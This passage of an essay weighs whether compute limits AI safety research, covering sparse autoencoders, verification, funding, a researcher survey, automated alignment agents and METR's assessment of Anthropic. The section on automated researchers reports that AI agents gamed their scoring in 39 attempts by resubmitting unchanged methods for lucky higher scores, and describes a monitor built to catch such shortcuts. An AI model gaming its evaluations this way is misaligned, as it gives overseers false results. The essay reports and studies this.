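Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suit AI chips fairly well because training them is nearly all matrix multiplication. The fit isn't perfect, since the chips are built for tables full of useful numbers and almost all of an SAE's features are zero. By the rule of six operations per weight, training takes

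12 × width × features

operations per token. The encoder has to calculate every feature to find out which ones are active, and this takes 2 × width × features. The rest of the work needs only the few hundred active features, so a program that skipped every zero could in principle reduce the total to about a sixth. Hooker listed a related kind of sparsity among the techniques that chips handled badly in 2020, and predicted that new chips and software would fix this. The sparse kernels that Google DeepMind used for Gemma Scope 2 are a fix of this kind. SAEs may still lose to linear probes on many safety tasks, but that has little to do with the chips.

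In formal verification, bound propagation has a clear hardware advantage over exact solvers because it runs well on GPUs. Exact solvers work through cases in an irregular order that suits CPUs better. This helps explain why GPU tools took the top places in the 2026 competition, although their designers had also adapted their methods to the hardware.

Exact solvers might do better on chips designed for them, but faster chips can't overcome the exponential growth in running time on hard problems. The choice of hardware therefore affects which verifier performs best on small networks but doesn't explain why nobody can verify a large language model.

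Proofs about ordinary software have benefited from AI chips by accident, much as neural networks did from graphics chips. Proof checkers run on CPUs, but language models now do much of the work of finding proofs, and they run on hardware that companies bought for chatbots and coding assistants.

Black-box testing has the greatest advantage because the software it needs already exists. Developers maintain an API for paying customers, with documentation, billing and chips that are always running. An auditor who has written a set of tests can often run them on a new model by changing one name in the code. White-box work needs software that saves the model's activations, as well as permission to use that software. The most convenient method can still be less effective. In the hidden-objective experiment, the only team restricted to prompts was also the only one that failed to find the objective.

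Most of this disadvantage comes from developers' control over access to their models rather than from a hardware lottery. Tools such as NNsight can already read a model's internals, but outsiders can't use them on Claude or GPT models without the developers' permission. Better tools would make access cheaper to provide, but developers would still have to allow it.

A hardware lottery might do more harm to methods that hardly exist yet. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that companies could concentrate on transformers because chips are optimised for them, and neglect designs that might be better in the long run. Its example is text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing one token at a time. A network designed to be easy to interpret or verify would have the same problem if it relied on unusual operations. The worry is reasonable, but there is no well-known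 case of a safer design failing only because it lacked suitable chips.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies to Hooker that researchers can influence hardware too. They can help create a market for new kinds of chip by writing algorithms and software for them before they are widely available. Safety researchers are probably too small a market to do this alone. Developing a single chip, at the cost Hooker gives, could use up the entire $71 million that METR raised. It is more realistic for safety researchers to write better software for chips that others have paid for.

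### Revenue and the upkeep of tools

Capability research also has a financial advantage that doesn't depend on which chips exist. A better model brings in customers, whose payments fund more chips and the engineers who maintain the software. Safety tools seldom earn enough to cover these costs.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on infrastructure for capability research and the same amount for safety research. The next year, capability research brings in $130 million and the safety tools bring in $20 million. The company can now increase its capability spending by 30 percent without outside money, but it has to find $80 million to keep its safety spending the same. If this continues for five years, capability spending reaches $371 million a year, while safety spending still depends on what managers or donors decide each year. The figures are invented, but the difference in growth would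 appear whenever only one of the activities pays for itself.

Hooker's history covers Thinking Machines, a company that in the 1980s built the Connection Machine, a computer that could do many calculations at once. The company went bankrupt after its initial funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran out. Hooker argues that such projects had too few ordinary customers to survive. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which also depends on grants, could face a similar problem when its federal award ends in 2028.

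Some safety work pays for itself. Companies need safeguards before they can sell certain models, and blockchain firms pay for proofs about their code. Safety research can also prevent expensive accidents, such as the Hugging Face attack. But a company's accounts don't show the accidents it avoided, and people outside the company may bear much of the harm from those that do happen. A company that considers only its own profits will therefore spend less on safety than would be best for everyone, even if every safety tool runs perfectly on its chips.

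### The case that compute is not the main obstacle

A shortage of people and ideas limits many parts of safety research. More chips wouldn't produce an accepted formula for honesty, and a team with plenty of compute but no better ideas might just train larger SAEs. If progress depends on finding methods that need little compute, like the Jacobian lens, a lab would do better to hire another good researcher than to give its current team more chips.

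Safety researchers also benefit greatly from capability research. Commercial demand paid for developing modern AI chips, and companies that want better models help maintain the software that runs on them. Open-weight models help even more, because researchers can download them without paying for their training. Commercial models also contribute directly to safety work. For example, Claude wrote one of the best verifiers. Safety researchers could do far less if they had to pay for all of this themselves.

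This is a strong argument against treating a small share of compute as proof of neglect, but a weaker one for thinking that safety research has enough resources. Researchers outside the laboratories don't get the closed models that most need examining, and the tools they do get from capability research were built for other purposes. Capability research also adds to their work, since each more capable model has new abilities to test and new ways to misbehave.

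### A survey of AI researchers

A survey published in 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University supports the view that people matter more than chips. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita et al., 2024) describes the method. The researchers collected contact details for about 27,000 authors at US institutions who had published in leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021, and for about 3,900 people in technical AI jobs in industry. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, mostly in June 2022. Of those who completed the survey, 67 percent worked in academia, 29 percent in industry and 3 percent in government.

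Ninety percent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project. Only 52 percent gave large amounts of compute the same rating. If their project's budget doubled, 52 percent would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

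Compute still mattered to many researchers. About three-quarters had at least sometimes revised projects in the previous two years because they lacked compute, although 43 percent had never rejected one for that reason. Those who already used the most compute were the most worried about getting more. Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project, though they may have used cheaper and slower chips.

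The question about a doubled budget comes closest to measuring the value of extra compute, because it is about how people would spend additional money. But it compares spending on compute with spending on staff, so it doesn't measure whether safety or capability research would gain more from an extra chip.

The results also can't show what limits safety researchers now. Gelles and colleagues didn't report results for safety research separately or ask about access to closed models, which is often a greater obstacle for safety researchers than chips. They ran the survey before ChatGPT came out, when far fewer people studied large language models, and noted that work on such models was an exception to their general finding because it needed a lot of compute. All respondents were in the United States, and if the survey went to everyone on the list, fewer than 2 percent answered.

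People also choose projects that suit their resources. One respondent wanted more compute but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who does this never has to reject a project for lack of chips, so the survey can understate how much compute influences what people study. The respondent added that there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects, so the loss might be small. In safety research, that depends on whether the most important problems are among those that need little compute.

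### Automated safety researchers

The survey also came before AI agents could do much research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported an attempt to automate one kind of safety work. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open-weight models. The behaviours included deception, flattery, making up facts and helping users who disguise a harmful request.

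Four agents first surveyed earlier research on the problem. Five others then worked in parallel, and each repeated the same steps:

1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, another AI model that rejects forbidden shortcuts such as training on the test questions.
4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, an Nvidia chip with about the same processing power as an H100.
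5. Send the model to a separate program for scoring, and share the result.

The program scored each test by how far the method moved the model from its original score towards a perfect one:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

For example, a model that goes from 40 to 70 out of 100 has closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of three to five tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only the easiest one. The program also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

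The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. The improvements carried over to tests the agents hadn't seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

However, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't see their results and try again. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. In another test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

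The experiments used little compute. If each of the 1,601 methods used its full half-hour, training took about 800 chip-hours, not counting evaluation or tests on larger models. By the earlier rough estimate of Anthropic's safety compute, its safety researchers have that much compute available every minute.

The agents' labour was also cheap. Chen and colleagues estimated that one agent cost about $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, and training 150 methods would add $300 at an assumed $4 an hour for an H200. The total for one behaviour would be $1,260, compared with $1,200 for a single idea that took a human researcher eight hours. These figures exclude the cost of designing the tests and the system, which people did.

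In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten behaviours in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. It tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had around 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Only Anthropic could have run this experiment, because it required an unreleased model.

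The results apply only to failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and their methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure. The agents also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that the researchers reported as best came from these attempts.

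Research without clear tests is harder to automate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research includes vague tasks whose results people can't easily check. Even agents that weren't trying to deceive anyone could produce work that looks convincing but contains systematic errors, and both people and other agents might miss them. A company might then deploy a model because it wrongly believed that researchers had solved the alignment problem. For this kind of work, skilled people would remain scarce even if agents wrote all the code.

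### How cheaper labour makes compute scarcer

Agents can produce more ideas than a laboratory has chips to test. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one that Ryan Greenblatt proposed for progress in AI software:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Labour includes the work of people and AI agents, and compute means the chips used to test their ideas. The two are complements, meaning that more of one makes an extra unit of the other more valuable. Researchers need chips to find out which ideas work, and without researchers there would be nothing useful to run on them.

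The formula may overstate how well labour can replace compute, since it allows unlimited progress with a fixed number of chips. In a stricter version,

progress = 1 / (0.55 / labour + 0.45 / compute),

even infinite labour can't raise progress above 2.2 times its starting level unless compute grows too. The table sets labour, compute and progress at 1 to begin with and shows what happens when labour becomes ten times as plentiful.

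| | Greenblatt's formula | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Progress with ten times the labour | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Progress with ten times the labour and twice the compute | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Gain from doubling compute, before labour increases | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Gain from doubling compute, after labour increases | 1.30 | 1.59 |

In both versions, extra compute becomes several times more valuable when labour is plentiful. A safety team that once had more chips than it had ideas for using them could therefore face a shortage with the same number of chips. The effect would be strongest for work that agents do well, such as the training methods in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and weakest where people still have to check every result.

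Capability researchers get the same cheap labour, so they will also want more chips. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to increase their compute in proportion. Safety teams may therefore need more compute just when competition for it is most intense. The agents also run on chips, which adds to the demand.

Safety research could fall behind capability research if its experiments take longer. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. They point out that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If each of 150 methods needed three days on one chip, testing them would take 10,800 chip-hours, compared with 75 at half an hour each. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve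 more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to predict which experiments will succeed, so that researchers run only the most promising ones.

### Evidence on compute limits at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers the best outside evidence on whether compute is holding back a frontier laboratory. METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, and data. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, it found no evidence that any would be a significant obstacle to capability progress over the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more detail.

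Anthropic's redactions also make the finding hard to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

Public estimates suggest that labour alone doesn't determine the speed of progress. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR estimated that capabilities were advancing only about twice as fast as before. With compute held fixed, twelve times as much labour would speed up progress 3.9-fold in Greenblatt's formula and 2.0-fold in the stricter version.

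The close match with the stricter version is weak evidence for that version. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and not everyone used the best model. Anthropic's spending on compute also grew a great deal over the year.

METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI labour, but Tadepalli puts the share below 50 percent after accounting for growth in R&D compute. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by 46 percent. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but R&D compute also includes the chips that run experiments.

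Compute may still be important to Anthropic despite METR's finding. If a company keeps buying chips, an investigator may never notice a shortage, even if progress would slow without the purchases. Anthropic's research also competes with its customers for chips. But if compute for experiments isn't a serious limit on Anthropic's capability research, moving a few percentage points of compute to safety should slow that research only a little.

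METR studied capability research, so its finding can't show whether Anthropic's safety teams have enough compute. It applies even less to outside researchers, who may have cheap agents but no access to Anthropic's models or chips.

Tadepalli's analysis also has implications for government policy. If extra R&D compute caused much of the acceleration, restricting that compute would be an effective way to slow capability research. Unless the restriction exempted safety research, it would also take compute from safety teams at a time when cheaper labour let them use more.
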